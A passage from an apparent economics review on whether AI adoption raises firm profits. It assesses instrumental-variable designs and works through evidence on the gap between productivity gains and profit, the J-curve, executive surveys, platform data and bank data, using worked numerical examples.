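This instrument deals well with reverse causality, because neither a French firm's windfall nor a French subsidy can cause the firm's US counterparts to adopt AI. But it doesn't address the objection about firm quality, because good management raises productivity on both continents. It also doesn't rule out global changes, such as a worldwide rise in demand for the products of innovative firms.

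Controlling for the traits used in the matching doesn't fully solve the problem, because the US adoption rate assigned to an EU firm depends only on those traits and the year. If the controls captured the traits completely, including how they interact and change over time, the instrument would have no variation left. With simpler controls, the estimate relies on the variation that remains. For example, if US adoption is especially high among firms that are both large and innovative, the researcher has to assume that being both has no extra effect on productivity.

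Even a small violation of this assumption could produce the result. According to Slashdot, 45% of large firms had deployed AI but only 24% of small ones, a gap of 21 percentage points. If the instrument shifted adoption by that much, an unexplained productivity difference of 0.84% would generate an estimate of 4%. The size of the estimate is plausible, but the matching makes it less convincing as a causal effect.

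A 4% gain in labour productivity also doesn't necessarily make firms more profitable. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. In the production formula introduced earlier, with a weight of 0.4 on capital and no change in total factor productivity, a 4% rise in output per worker requires about 10% more capital per worker. The extra capital adds to assets and depreciation, and adopters also pay higher wages, so ROA could rise or fall.

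### Industry averages

A simpler instrument, common in studies of listed firms, is the average adoption rate of the other firms in the same industry. The rationale is that peers' adoption reflects how useful AI is in a firm's line of business but does not depend on the firm's own management. Aldasoro and colleagues use a more refined version, with peers from another continent matched on more than industry.

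An industry's average AI adoption is an invalid instrument if it is correlated with demand, which also affects ROA. Suppose 60% of software firms and 20% of food producers use AI, and their average ROA is 9% and 7%. If AI has no effect and software firms earn more only because demand for software is high, the IV estimate would still be 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 percentage points. Industry fixed effects would remove a constant ROA gap between industries, but not the effect of a software boom that coincides with the spread of AI.

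Peers' AI adoption can also affect a firm's profits directly through competition, since peers in the same market are its rivals. Aldasoro and colleagues use foreign peers, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it for firms that compete internationally.

Adding industry-by-year fixed effects to address the demand problem defeats the purpose of the instrument. Suppose an industry has 11 firms, six of which use AI. For each adopter, five of the ten other firms use AI, so the instrument is 50%. For each non-adopter, six of the ten do, so it is 60%. Within the industry, the instrument is just the firm's own decision in reverse. If all industries have the same number of firms, the first stage would look perfect, but two-stage least squares would give exactly the same estimate as an ordinary regression, with all of its selection bias.

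### The firm's own past adoption

Some researchers use last year's adoption as an instrument for this year's. It is easy to obtain and almost always passes the test for strength, because most firms that used AI last year still do. But whatever led a firm to adopt last year may still affect its profit now.

In the earlier example of good and weak firms, AI has no effect, but 60 of 100 good firms use it, compared with 20 of 100 weak ones. Good firms have an ROA of 10% and weak ones 4%. Suppose 50 of the good firms and 15 of the weak ones were already using AI last year.

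| | Used AI last year | Did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good firms | 50 | 50 | |
| Weak firms | 15 | 85 | |
| Share using AI now | 100% | 11% | 89 points |
| Average ROA now | 8.6% | 6.2% | 2.4 points |

The instrumented estimate is 2.4 ÷ 0.89 = 2.7 percentage points, slightly worse than the false gain of 2.5 points in the ordinary comparison. An instrument can therefore be very strong, here with a first-stage F over 500, and still be completely invalid.

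Firm fixed effects would remove lasting differences in quality between firms, but not the influence of persistent shocks or forward-looking decisions. Yu and colleagues warned about both problems when they used last year's adoption as a regressor. The problems apply equally when last year's adoption is the instrument, because both link it to this year's profit through something other than AI.

### AI research at nearby laboratories

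Regional averages have the same problem as industry averages, because a local boom can raise both AI adoption and profit. Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, avoid part of this problem by using research done outside firms. Their instrument is the number of AI patents that universities and federal laboratories near a firm's inventors obtained over roughly the previous five years. They reason that inventors learn most from nearby research.

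Morse and Nain measure how much firms outside information technology build on AI in their inventions, using the share of a firm's patents each year that cite an AI patent. One such invention is a surgical device whose image processing is based on earlier work in facial recognition. The measure is closer to invention than to everyday use, and its correlation with Babina and colleagues' measure of AI staff is only about 0.1. The data run from 1979 to 2024, and the definition of an AI patent includes a broad category for digital computers, so some of the "AI" is probably ordinary computing.

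The regressions include a separate effect for each local labour market in each year. This controls for any local boom that affects all firms in the area equally, which is not possible with most regional instruments. The instrument still varies between firms in the same area because about 20% of patents have inventors who work away from the firm's location. For example, a manufacturer in Iowa with engineers in Pittsburgh would be more exposed to Carnegie Mellon's research than neighbouring firms in Iowa.

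The study reports profit as well as growth. The table shows the estimated effect of a ten-point increase in the share of patents that cite AI, among firms that had recently obtained a patent.

| Years ahead | Gross profit, ordinary estimate | Gross profit, instrumented | Physical capital, instrumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4% | +2.3% | +4.3% |
| 2 | +0.8% | +3.7% | +6.8% |
| 3 | +1.0% | +3.3% | +6.3% |
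| 5 | +1.4% | +3.7% | +4.2% |

All the estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level except the last one for capital, which is significant at the 10% level. In the instrumented estimates, sales also rise in the first two years, but total factor productivity and the cost of goods sold as a share of sales do not change significantly. Morse and Nain conclude that these firms gain mainly from higher revenue rather than greater efficiency.

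This growth in profit does not imply higher profitability. After two years, gross profit is 3.7% higher but physical capital is 6.8% higher, so gross profit per unit of capital is about 3% lower. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the ratio fell, but they provide no evidence that it rose.

Gross profit is also an incomplete measure because it is sales minus only the cost of goods sold, which leaves out most spending on research, administration and marketing. A firm that hires more engineers to develop AI-based products could report higher gross profit and lower net income. Morse and Nain also use the logarithm of gross profit, so their estimates exclude firm-years when it was negative.

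The instrument is strong, with a first-stage F above 200 for gross profit. But the instrumented estimates are about six times the ordinary ones after one year and almost three times after five. Measurement error could explain some of this gap, because a firm with a single patent has a share of either 0% or 100%, a very noisy measure of how much it has learned from AI. The other possibility is that the instrument affects profit directly.

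Places where universities produce many AI patents probably also produce advances in materials, medicine and software, and a firm with inventors there could profit from those advances without using AI. Babina and colleagues control for the strength of other computer science, but Morse and Nain list no similar control. Firms also choose where to employ inventors, and a company that opens a laboratory near a leading university may be pursuing a wider plan for growth.

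The way the instrument is built could also be a problem. Morse and Nain calculate it from the locations of the inventors on a firm's patents that year, but most firms in their full sample have no patents in a typical year. If the instrument is zero in those years, it also reflects whether the firm obtained any patents. Firms that did would then have higher values of the instrument and probably higher profits too. The regressions control for the previous year's patents, which would reduce this problem but not necessarily remove it. The same problem could also help explain why the first stage is so strong.

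### Which designs estimate profitability?

None of the studies that use the main instruments for AI use estimate its effect on ROA or return on equity. Babina and colleagues study growth and productivity, and Aldasoro and colleagues study productivity and employment. Acharya and colleagues come closest with their cost ratios, which suggest no change in EBITDA margins. Morse and Nain estimate growth in gross profit. In the table, only Ahmadi and colleagues estimate the effect on ROA itself, and their design applies to firms that invent AI.

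Industry averages and past adoption can be used with any outcome, including ROA, because they require no data beyond the panel. But they also have the most obvious ways of affecting profit other than through current AI adoption, so a study of ROA that relies on either is not much more convincing than an ordinary regression with good controls.

| Design | Instrument | Main outcomes | Likely compliers | Main threat |
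|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Share of technical staff in 2010 from universities strong in AI | Sales, employment, market value | Mostly larger non-technology firms that lacked AI specialists | Graduates' other skills; local growth after 2010 |
| Acharya and colleagues | The same | Patents, productivity, cost ratios | Patenting firms that needed specialists to use AI software | Lasting differences between firms in the same industry |
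| Aldasoro and colleagues | Adoption by similar US firms | Labour productivity, employment | EU firms that adopt when AI suits their type of business | Management and other matched traits raise productivity directly |
| Morse and Nain | AI patents of universities and federal laboratories near the firm's inventors | Employment, sales, gross profit, capital | Firms outside information technology whose inventors learn from nearby research | Other university research; choice of where to employ inventors |
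| Ahmadi and colleagues | R&D tax credits combined with exposure to AI | ROA and its volatility | Firms that invent more AI when research is cheaper | Exposed industries may profit more from R&D for other reasons |
| Industry average | Adoption by other firms in the industry | Any, including ROA | Firms that follow their peers | Shared demand; competition |
| Past adoption | The firm's own adoption last year | Any, including ROA | Firms that keep using AI once they have adopted it | Lasting firm quality; persistent shocks to profit |

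## Do productivity gains become profits, and how long does it take?

A correct estimate of AI's effect on productivity does not show who receives the gain or when. Customers, employees and AI suppliers can each take a share, and a firm may pay to adopt AI years before it benefits.

### Who keeps the gain?

Suppose every firm in an industry sells a product for 100 and spends 80 to make each unit. AI cuts the unit cost to 76. The effect on an adopter's margin depends on its rivals.

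| Situation | Price | Unit cost | Profit per unit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| One firm adopts | 100 | 76 | 24 | 24% |
| All firms adopt and the price falls | 95 | 76 | 19 | 20% |
| A firm that doesn't adopt after its rivals do | 95 | 80 | 15 | 15.8% |

A lone adopter keeps the whole saving of 4 per unit, and its margin rises from 20% to 24%. If all its rivals adopt too and competition pushes the price down from 100 to 95, the margin returns to 20%. Customers then pay 5 less per unit, which is the full saving plus 1 of the firms' earlier profit, so each firm would have to sell about 5% more units to earn the same total profit as before. In both cases, an adopter gets 5.3% more physical output from each unit of cost than it did before adopting.

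In the last row, adopters' margins end up 4.2 points above those of the firm that did not adopt, but no higher than before AI. A difference-in-differences study comparing adopters with other firms would count that firm's loss as a gain from AI, as it would the rivals' losses in the lottery example.

Employees and suppliers can also claim part of the saving. If AI saves the lone adopter 4 per unit before fees, but the AI supplier charges 2 and employees get 1 in higher pay, the unit cost falls only to 79 and the margin rises to 21%. The supplier could raise its price later, once the firm has rebuilt its work around the system. If several suppliers offer similar models, competition would limit what each can charge.

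In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson calls a business's productivity one of the best predictors of its survival, growth, wages and prices. A firm can therefore gain from productivity by surviving or growing, even if its margin stays the same.

### The precedent of computers

Economists asked the same question about computers in the 1990s. In *Productivity, Business Profitability, and Consumer Surplus*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996) separated three questions that earlier researchers had often confused: whether computers raised output, whether they raised profit, and whether they benefited consumers. The figures below come from an earlier version, *The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994), which combines a survey of computers at 367 large US firms with the firms' published accounts. The data cover 1988 to 1992 and total 1,248 firm-years.

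To measure productivity, Hitt and Brynjolfsson related each firm's value added to its computer capital, other capital and labour. They estimated that 1% more computer capital raised value added by 0.0307%. Computer capital was worth about 3.55% of a year's value added, so an extra dollar of it raised value added by about 87 cents a year (0.0307 ÷ 0.0355), compared with less than 9 cents for an extra dollar of other capital. The net return on computers was significantly above zero even if they cost 34% of their value each year in depreciation and financing.

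The same firms showed no clear gain in profitability. The regressions controlled for size, sector and year, and measured profit before tax.

| Outcome | Coefficient on log computer capital | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −0.0003 | 0.0022 |
| Return on equity | +0.0062 | 0.0076 |
| Total return to shareholders | −0.0165 | 0.0079 |

A firm with twice the computer capital of a similar firm had a return on assets about 0.02 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +0.3 points. The negative association between computer capital and shareholders' returns is statistically significant, but when Hitt and Brynjolfsson analysed each year separately, they found it only for 1990.

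They did not treat the ROA result as proof of no effect. They calculated that, if their productivity estimate was right, computers should have added about 0.7 points to ROA, which is less than the standard error of 0.95 points they reported for this total effect.

Doubling computer capital would add about $67 million a year to the average firm's value added, according to the productivity estimate. The extra computers would cost $37 million a year at the 34% rate, leaving $29 million (figures are rounded). This is 0.35% of the firm's capital and probably a smaller share of its total assets. The expected gain in ROA is therefore close to the upper end of the confidence interval, and the data neither show nor clearly rule out a gain of that size.

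The wording of the 1996 versions reflects this uncertainty. The working paper, *Productivity without Profit?* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1996), says that the benefits had not led to unusually high profitability. In the abstract of the published article, Hitt and Brynjolfsson say only that they found no evidence that the benefits had done so.

To estimate the benefit to consumers, they used the rapid fall in computer prices. For 1990, they multiplied the price fall (about 18% in logarithms) by computers' average share of value added (2.7%) and by value added of about $850 billion, which gives $4.1 billion. The figure for 1992 was $7.5 billion. This method assumes that competition passes the benefit on to consumers, so it measures the size of the benefit but does not test whether consumers or shareholders received it.

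Hitt and Brynjolfsson explain the combination of results through barriers to entry, such as patents or economies of scale, which protect a firm's profits from new competitors. If every firm can buy the same computers, they all will, and none will gain an advantage. Computers can even lower profits by making it easier for customers to compare suppliers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cite research on banking, where technology such as cash machines created a lot of value but also intensified competition. A firm that subscribes to the same AI model as its rivals is in a similar position, unless it has something they can't buy, such as its own data.

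### Productivity without margins among makers of AI devices

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* reports a similar pair of results for AI. It studies firms that build AI into the devices they sell, not hospitals or other firms that use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear a device before a firm can sell it, and publishes a list of those that use AI, so the paper does not have to rely on what firms write about AI. The list contained 1,247 devices in December 2025.

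The study's model has three equations. The first predicts a firm's AI research collaborations from its AI publications and distance from the nearest AI research centre. The second predicts the number of AI devices from those collaborations and the firm's earlier AI patents. The third relates performance to the number of devices.

Only the productivity gains remained when the three equations were estimated jointly. In the full sample, each additional device is associated with about 17% higher value added per employee. It is also associated with a 1.4% relative increase in profit margin. For a firm with a 10% margin, that would mean a rise to 10.14%, with a confidence interval from about 9.9% to 10.4%, which includes no change. The productivity estimate is more than three times as large as when the equations are estimated in sequence, so the size of the gain is uncertain, although both estimates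 are positive.

The researchers suggest that new competitors reduced the prices firms could charge, even though the productivity gains persisted. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the measures well. Value added is calculated from a firm's sales, so lower prices would reduce value added per employee as well as the margin. Value added pays for wages, depreciation, interest, tax and profit. If it rose by 17% per employee and margins hardly changed, higher pay or more expensive equipment is a more likely explanation than lower prices.

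The two results may also describe different firms. In the sequential estimates, the productivity regression covers 433 firms and the margin regression covers 590. The margin regressions use logarithms, which are undefined for losses, so they probably leave out firms' loss-making years. Because many firms appear only once, the model has no firm fixed effects, so its estimates may reflect more productive firms introducing more AI devices.

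### When the gain never reaches the firm's output

The medical-device firms at least had higher firm-wide productivity. AI can also speed up one task without raising a firm's output, which leaves no gain to share. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this in software development, using about 300 million work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records cover the stages from writing code to completing a project.

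One study used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. It argues that the parallel trends assumption is plausible because the time firms need for security checks, legal approval and pilots varies for reasons unrelated to growth.

| Outcome | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
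| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work, even though code increased by 30%. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, in which other engineers check a change before the firm uses it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

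If a team writes 100 code changes a week and can review 100, using AI to write 130 adds nothing to output until the team can review more. Reviewing might also slow down if the new code needs more correction. Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the completed tasks would be expected to take, which suggests that a gain in output was not hidden by tasks becoming larger.

Chen and Stratton did not measure profit. They found no significant change in employment, and for agents they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total headcount. If pay per worker also stayed the same, a firm would have the same payroll plus the cost of the tools, so it would need higher output or better software to increase its profit. Firms might later increase output or improve their software by automating reviews or moving engineers into them, so the result applies to the early years of these tools and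 does not show a permanent limit.

### The productivity J-curve

The best-known account of such delays is the productivity J-curve, proposed by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. To use a new technology well, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff and organise its data. This work creates intangible capital, which produces value for years but which economic statistics mostly don't count. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build this capital and too high when they later use it.

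For example, a firm has ten workers who each produce 50 in value added a year. For one year, two of them stop making products and prepare the firm for AI. Their work creates intangible capital worth 100, which then adds 20 a year to output.

| | Before | Investment year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value added | 500 | 400 | 520 |
| Intangible capital created | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Output from intangible capital | 0 | 0 | 20 |
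| Change in measured productivity from before | | −20% | +4% |

In the investment year, the firm produces 500 as usual, but the statistics omit the 100 of intangible capital. In later years, they include the extra 20 of output but not the capital that produced it, so the return on the investment looks like greater efficiency, even though the firm's true efficiency never changed.

*Beyond computation* estimates that official figures may understate the capital associated with computers, including intangible assets, by a factor of five or more. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of work by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that the long-term benefits of computers were two to eight times the short-term ones. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off.

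The same spending can reduce both measured productivity and accounting profit, but the two dips are different. In the example, profit also falls by 100 in the investment year, because the firm expenses the pay of all ten workers but sells the output of only eight. If it could capitalise part of that cost, its profit would fall less than its measured productivity. Productivity can also recover when profit doesn't. If rivals make the same investment and prices fall, the firm may never earn back the 100.

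Yu and colleagues found a J-curve in S&P 500 firms' margins, but it runs across stages of AI adoption rather than over time, so it can't show how long a recovery takes.

### Evidence from US manufacturing

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in confidential Census Bureau data. They used a 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and a panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The AI included machine vision and systems for quality control or maintenance, all of it from before ChatGPT. Only about 23% of plants used any AI in 2021.

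The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. Average profit was $11 million in the plant data and $19.5 million in the firm data.

| Method | Total factor productivity | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, with controls | −1.3% | +$0.08 million (not significant) |
| Plants in 2021, instrumental variable | −44% | −$11.3 million |
| Changes within firms, 2012–2017 | −1.9% | −$4.1 million (10% level) |

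All three methods find lower productivity, but by very different amounts. An April 2025 version of the paper by McElheran and colleagues estimated the loss at around 60 percentage points using an instrumental variable. The December version's coefficient is −0.587 in logarithms, or −44%, so the earlier figure was probably a similar coefficient that hadn't been converted to a percentage.

The instrument is whether a plant's manager did *not* name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. McElheran and colleagues reason that AI skills affect adoption but, after controlling for education and management practices, are unrelated to how well a plant otherwise runs. The shares naming each barrier add up to almost 100%, so each manager seems to have chosen one answer. If so, the instrument compares the 12% who named expertise with everyone else, mostly managers who named cost (43%) or a lack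 of uses for AI (28%). A plant that can't afford AI or sees no use for it may be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI, which would violate the exclusion restriction and make AI look harmful.

Even a small violation would matter because the first stage is small. Plants in the second group used only 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and their value added was about 6% lower, holding employment and other controls constant. Dividing by the first stage multiplies this difference by 12. Similarly, the $11.3 million loss comes from a difference of about $0.9 million between the two groups.

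McElheran and colleagues ran placebo tests on two kinds of plant where the instrument did not predict AI use: those that make small custom orders and those that are their firm's only plant. The instrument had no significant relationship with output in either group. But both confidence intervals include the 6% difference found in the full sample, so the tests could easily have missed an effect of the instrument on output through something other than AI use. McElheran and colleagues describe the instrumented results as one part of a larger body of evidence and apply them to the roughly 3% of plants whose adoption depended on the instrument.

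The changes within firms are a more credible guide to a typical manufacturer, although falling demand could have both lowered a firm's productivity and led it to try AI. McElheran and colleagues also had to assume that no firm used AI in 2012.

McElheran and colleagues argue that the productivity losses reflect real disruption and not just unmeasured investment. In the instrumented estimates, AI use increased inventories of half-finished goods and the number of robots, and reduced employment. The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old, where managers abandoned practices such as reviewing performance indicators with staff. They estimate that abandoning these practices explains about half of the loss at older plants. These results depend on the same instrument, so the same doubts apply.

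### How long does the recovery take?

McElheran and colleagues then followed firms from 2017 to 2021. Over those four years, firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had higher growth in employment (by 0.8 percentage points), revenue (0.5 points) and labour productivity (0.3 points). The researchers did not report profit for this period, so the study shows a fall in profit but not whether profit later recovered.

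The gains are also small relative to the earlier losses. Between 2012 and 2017, the same difference in AI use was associated with 2.6% lower sales from the same inputs. If revenue continued to catch up by 0.5% every four years, it would take about 22 years to make up that loss. This comparison is rough because the later estimate does not hold inputs constant and growth could accelerate. Younger firms grew faster after adopting AI, so they might recover sooner.

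These estimates may overstate the recovery because they include only firms that survived until 2021. If AI projects drove some firms out of business, the survivors' growth would be higher than a new adopter could expect. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the longer-run estimates probably have some upward bias. They also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say when the gains begin to exceed the costs.

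### A delayed return or no return?

A J-curve makes early losses hard to interpret because a good investment and a bad one can look the same at first. The table shows the effect of two AI projects on annual profit, compared with what each firm would have earned without AI. Both firms expense all their costs.

| Project | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
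| Delayed return | −20 | −10 | +5 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +5 |
| No return | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

Profit rises after the first year in both cases, but for the second firm this is only because it has stopped spending. To show a real return, profit must exceed what the firm would have earned without AI, and a worthwhile project must also recover its earlier costs. The first project recovers them only in year 6, even ignoring interest. In a panel that ended in year 3, the two firms' profits would differ by just 5, or about 0.6 percentage points of ROA for a firm with assets of 800, and ordinary fluctuations in profit would easily hide a difference that small.

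To tell the two apart, researchers would need the date each firm began using AI and its profit for several years before and after. They would also need its annual spending on AI, including training and reorganisation, to separate a fall in investment from a rise in earnings. McElheran and colleagues' measure of profit deducts wages and purchased services immediately, so it combines what firms spent on introducing AI with the output they lost. The data would also have to include firms that abandoned AI or went out of business.

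Firms' internal records could give an earlier indication of whether an AI project will pay off. If it will, error rates, delivery times or output per hour should usually improve before profit does. Researchers should also decide in advance how long to wait. Otherwise, they could explain away any disappointing result by saying the gains have not arrived yet.

### Why share prices can't replace profits

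Share prices can rise before profits do, because investors price in profits they expect years from now. A rise in market value therefore does not show that a firm has become more profitable. Yu and colleagues describe the valuation ratio Tobin's q as a forward-looking proxy for growth opportunities and expected profitability.

Suppose investors expect a firm to earn 80 a year indefinitely and require a return of 8%, so the firm is worth 1,000. It announces an AI programme, and investors now expect it to earn 100 a year from year 4 onwards. The extra 20 a year will be worth 250 at the end of year 3, or about 198 today, so the firm's market value rises by about 20% immediately, although its profit does not change for three years. If the programme later fails, a study that ends in year 3 will still record a large gain in value.

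A researcher who looked only at share returns from year 4 onwards could make the opposite error and conclude that AI had no effect. If the programme succeeds exactly as investors expected, the share price will not jump when the extra profit arrives, because the price already reflects that profit.

Market value also changes for reasons unrelated to a firm's earnings. If investors in the same firm required a return of 7% instead of 8%, its value would rise by 14% with no change in expected profit. A firm that doubles in size at a constant ROA can also double in value, so the higher market value that Babina and colleagues found among firms that invested in AI does not necessarily mean those firms became more profitable.

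Hitt and Brynjolfsson's work on computers shows how unstable such evidence can be. They related firms' market value to computer capital in four regressions. The coefficient was positive in all four but significant only in the one that controlled for advertising and not for research and development. It was close to zero in the regression with the most data (1,255 firm-years).

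## What do surveys, small businesses and online platforms add?

Annual accounts report a listed firm's profit but seldom how much it uses AI. Other data can show AI use more directly. An online marketplace can log every request a seller makes to an AI tool, a bank can see which customers pay for one, and a survey team can ask executives what has changed. A marketplace can also run randomised experiments. But these data mostly cover different firms, often very small ones, and usually measure sales instead of profit.

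### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, who answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They belong to survey panels run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Adoption ranged from 59% of firms in Australia to 78% in the US. Yet 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

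Some of these executives work at firms that don't use AI. If the 89% covers every firm in the survey and only users reported an effect, about 16% of users (11 ÷ 69) reported a change in productivity. Many of the others may use AI only lightly, since a firm counts as a user if it uses any AI. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

They expect larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from employing fewer people. US executives expect productivity to rise by 2.25%.

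The forecasts cover productivity, output and employment, so what they imply for profit depends on costs and prices. Suppose a firm has sales of 1,000, wages of 300 and purchased inputs of 500 that grow in line with sales. If the average forecast is correct and prices stay the same, sales rise by 8, inputs rise by 4 and wages fall by about 2, so profit rises by about 6 before the cost of AI. AI fees of 6 or a 0.6% fall in the firm's prices would cancel that gain.

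### What executives can and cannot know

Executives know what their firm bought, which teams use it and whether it has changed their hiring plans. They also have less reason to exaggerate in these surveys than on an earnings call, because the US and UK panels don't pay their members and the answers go to researchers rather than investors.

But to report the effect of AI, an executive has to estimate how the firm would have done without it. Suppose a firm's sales per employee normally rise or fall by 5% from year to year, and AI adds 1%. The executive sees a rise of 6% in a good year or a fall of 4% in a bad one, and can't tell from either figure how much AI contributed. Some of the executives who reported no effect may therefore have missed a small one.

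Competition makes it harder for executives to judge whether AI helped their firm. If a firm and its rivals all adopt AI and its sales stay flat, its executives may conclude that AI had no effect, although the firm might have lost customers without it.

Executives may also overlook people they never hired. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, used monthly payroll records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen behind their trend by 11% more than non-adopters had. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, so an executive who remembers no job cuts might report that AI had no effect on employment. However, fast-growing firms often slow down anyway, so some of the gap may be a return to normal growth.

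*Firm Data on AI* supports its forecasts by showing that the executives are good at predicting their firm's sales and employment a year ahead. This is evidence that they know their business, but it doesn't test whether they can isolate the effect of AI. Executives and employees also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment. US employees who were asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

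### Small sellers on a Chinese platform

With usage logs, researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024, sellers could use it to create and edit product images, videos, titles and other listing material. In July 2024, the platform added tools that produce daily performance reports, suggest products and suppliers, and help with promotions and customer service. The first month is free, and each month after that costs 99 yuan (about $14).

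The logs record which sellers used the AI and for what, and the platform links them to each seller's monthly operations and sales from October 2023 to July 2025. This largely solves the labelling problem that affects studies of annual reports. The data also cover very small firms, which studies of job adverts and patents miss.

Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared the changes in their sales. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%. The average order therefore grew by about 3% (1.516 ÷ 1.470), so adopters don't seem to have won the extra orders through large price cuts. They also reached more customers, updated their product lines faster and spent less staff time on each order. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

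Sellers still chose whether and when to adopt. A seller who decides to expand might subscribe to the AI tools, add products and buy more advertising in the same month. Matching sellers on past sales can't separate that seller from one who had no such plans. The records also begin only six months before the first tools launched, which leaves little data for checking whether the earliest adopters were already growing faster.

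Barwick and colleagues report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm the result. Their value depends on the exclusion restriction, which is hard to satisfy on a platform that also controls search rankings, promotions and advice to sellers. For example, platform staff might encourage some sellers to try the AI and improve their shop pages at the same time. If the encouragement raised adoption by 10 percentage points and the page improvements raised average sales by 2%, the improvements would add 20 percentage points (2 ÷ 0.10) to the estimated effect of AI.

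Adopters may also have taken customers from the sellers in the comparison group. If adopters' sales rose by 30% and their matches lost 14%, the gap would be about 51% (1.30 ÷ 0.86). Barwick and colleagues tested for this by looking at whole product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had more trouble finding each other before the AI arrived, existing firms sold more, more firms entered and more new products appeared. They conclude that AI expanded these markets rather than just moving sales between sellers. Some of the growth could still have come from customers who switched from other shopping sites, whose sales the platform's records would not include.

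The main results cover sales, orders and staff time, but not profit. Suppose a seller has monthly sales of 100,000 yuan and keeps 15% of each extra sale after paying for goods and delivery. A 51.6% increase in sales would add 7,740 yuan to monthly profit before the subscription fee, or 7,641 after it. But if the seller also spent an extra 7,641 yuan a month on advertising to attract those orders, profit would not change, even though sales would still be 51.6% higher.

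### Randomised experiments in online retail

Two of the same researchers, Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan, also worked on seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller effects in most of them. The platform randomly chose which consumers (or, in one experiment, which products) got a version of the service with generative AI. Prices and other inputs were the same in both groups.

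A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%, but its control group had no live support. AI that refined search queries or wrote product descriptions typically raised sales by 2–3%, and AI in advertising had no detectable effect. The gains came mainly from more consumers making a purchase. Average spending per purchase hardly changed, and consumers did not return more products.

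These effects are not directly comparable with the 51.6% figure. Each experiment tested one use of AI at a company with established technology, whereas the Chinese sellers got a set of tools, and many had probably done the same work by hand. The experiments also mostly measured how much each consumer spent on the platform, so a purchase that moved from another seller to an adopter added nothing, but it would count as a gain for the adopter in a comparison of sellers. Selection could still explain part of the difference, because randomisation rules it out in the experiments.

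Higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profit, even when a randomised experiment shows that AI caused the increase. Fang and colleagues estimate that the four applications with detailed data and positive effects added about $5 a year in sales per consumer. If the platform took an 8% commission, it would earn 40 cents of that, out of which it would have to pay for the AI. Managers had also chosen the uses they considered most promising, so the average use of AI at the company may have raised sales by less.

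### Small businesses that keep paying for AI

Bank records show spending as well as sales. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) uses anonymised transactions from about 124,000 small US businesses. It compares those that began paying for AI services consistently with those that had tried AI but were not using it regularly.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* that regular users earned an average of about $47,000 in additional revenue in the first year, or about 4% of the $1.2 million they had averaged the year before. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and the Institute concluded that margins "remain largely unchanged". Regular users also spent a larger share of their card payments on software and digital marketing.

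The difference between the two estimates is $16,000. For a firm with revenue of $1.2 million and a 10% margin, an extra $16,000 would raise profit by 13%, from $120,000 to $136,000, but would raise the margin by less than one percentage point, to 10.9%. Because both estimates are uncertain, the true gain in profit could be much smaller or larger. Bank transactions do not give the value of a firm's assets, so they cannot be used to calculate return on assets.

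Every business in the comparison group was interested enough to try AI, which removes one source of bias. The comparison still doesn't account for other differences between businesses that keep paying and those that stop. A growing business can easily afford to keep its AI subscription, while one that is losing customers may cancel.

Suppose 1,000 businesses try AI and it has no effect. Suppose also that revenue grows by 10% at half of them and by 2% at the other half.

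| | Keep paying | Stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses growing by 10% | 375 | 125 |
| Businesses growing by 2% | 125 | 375 |
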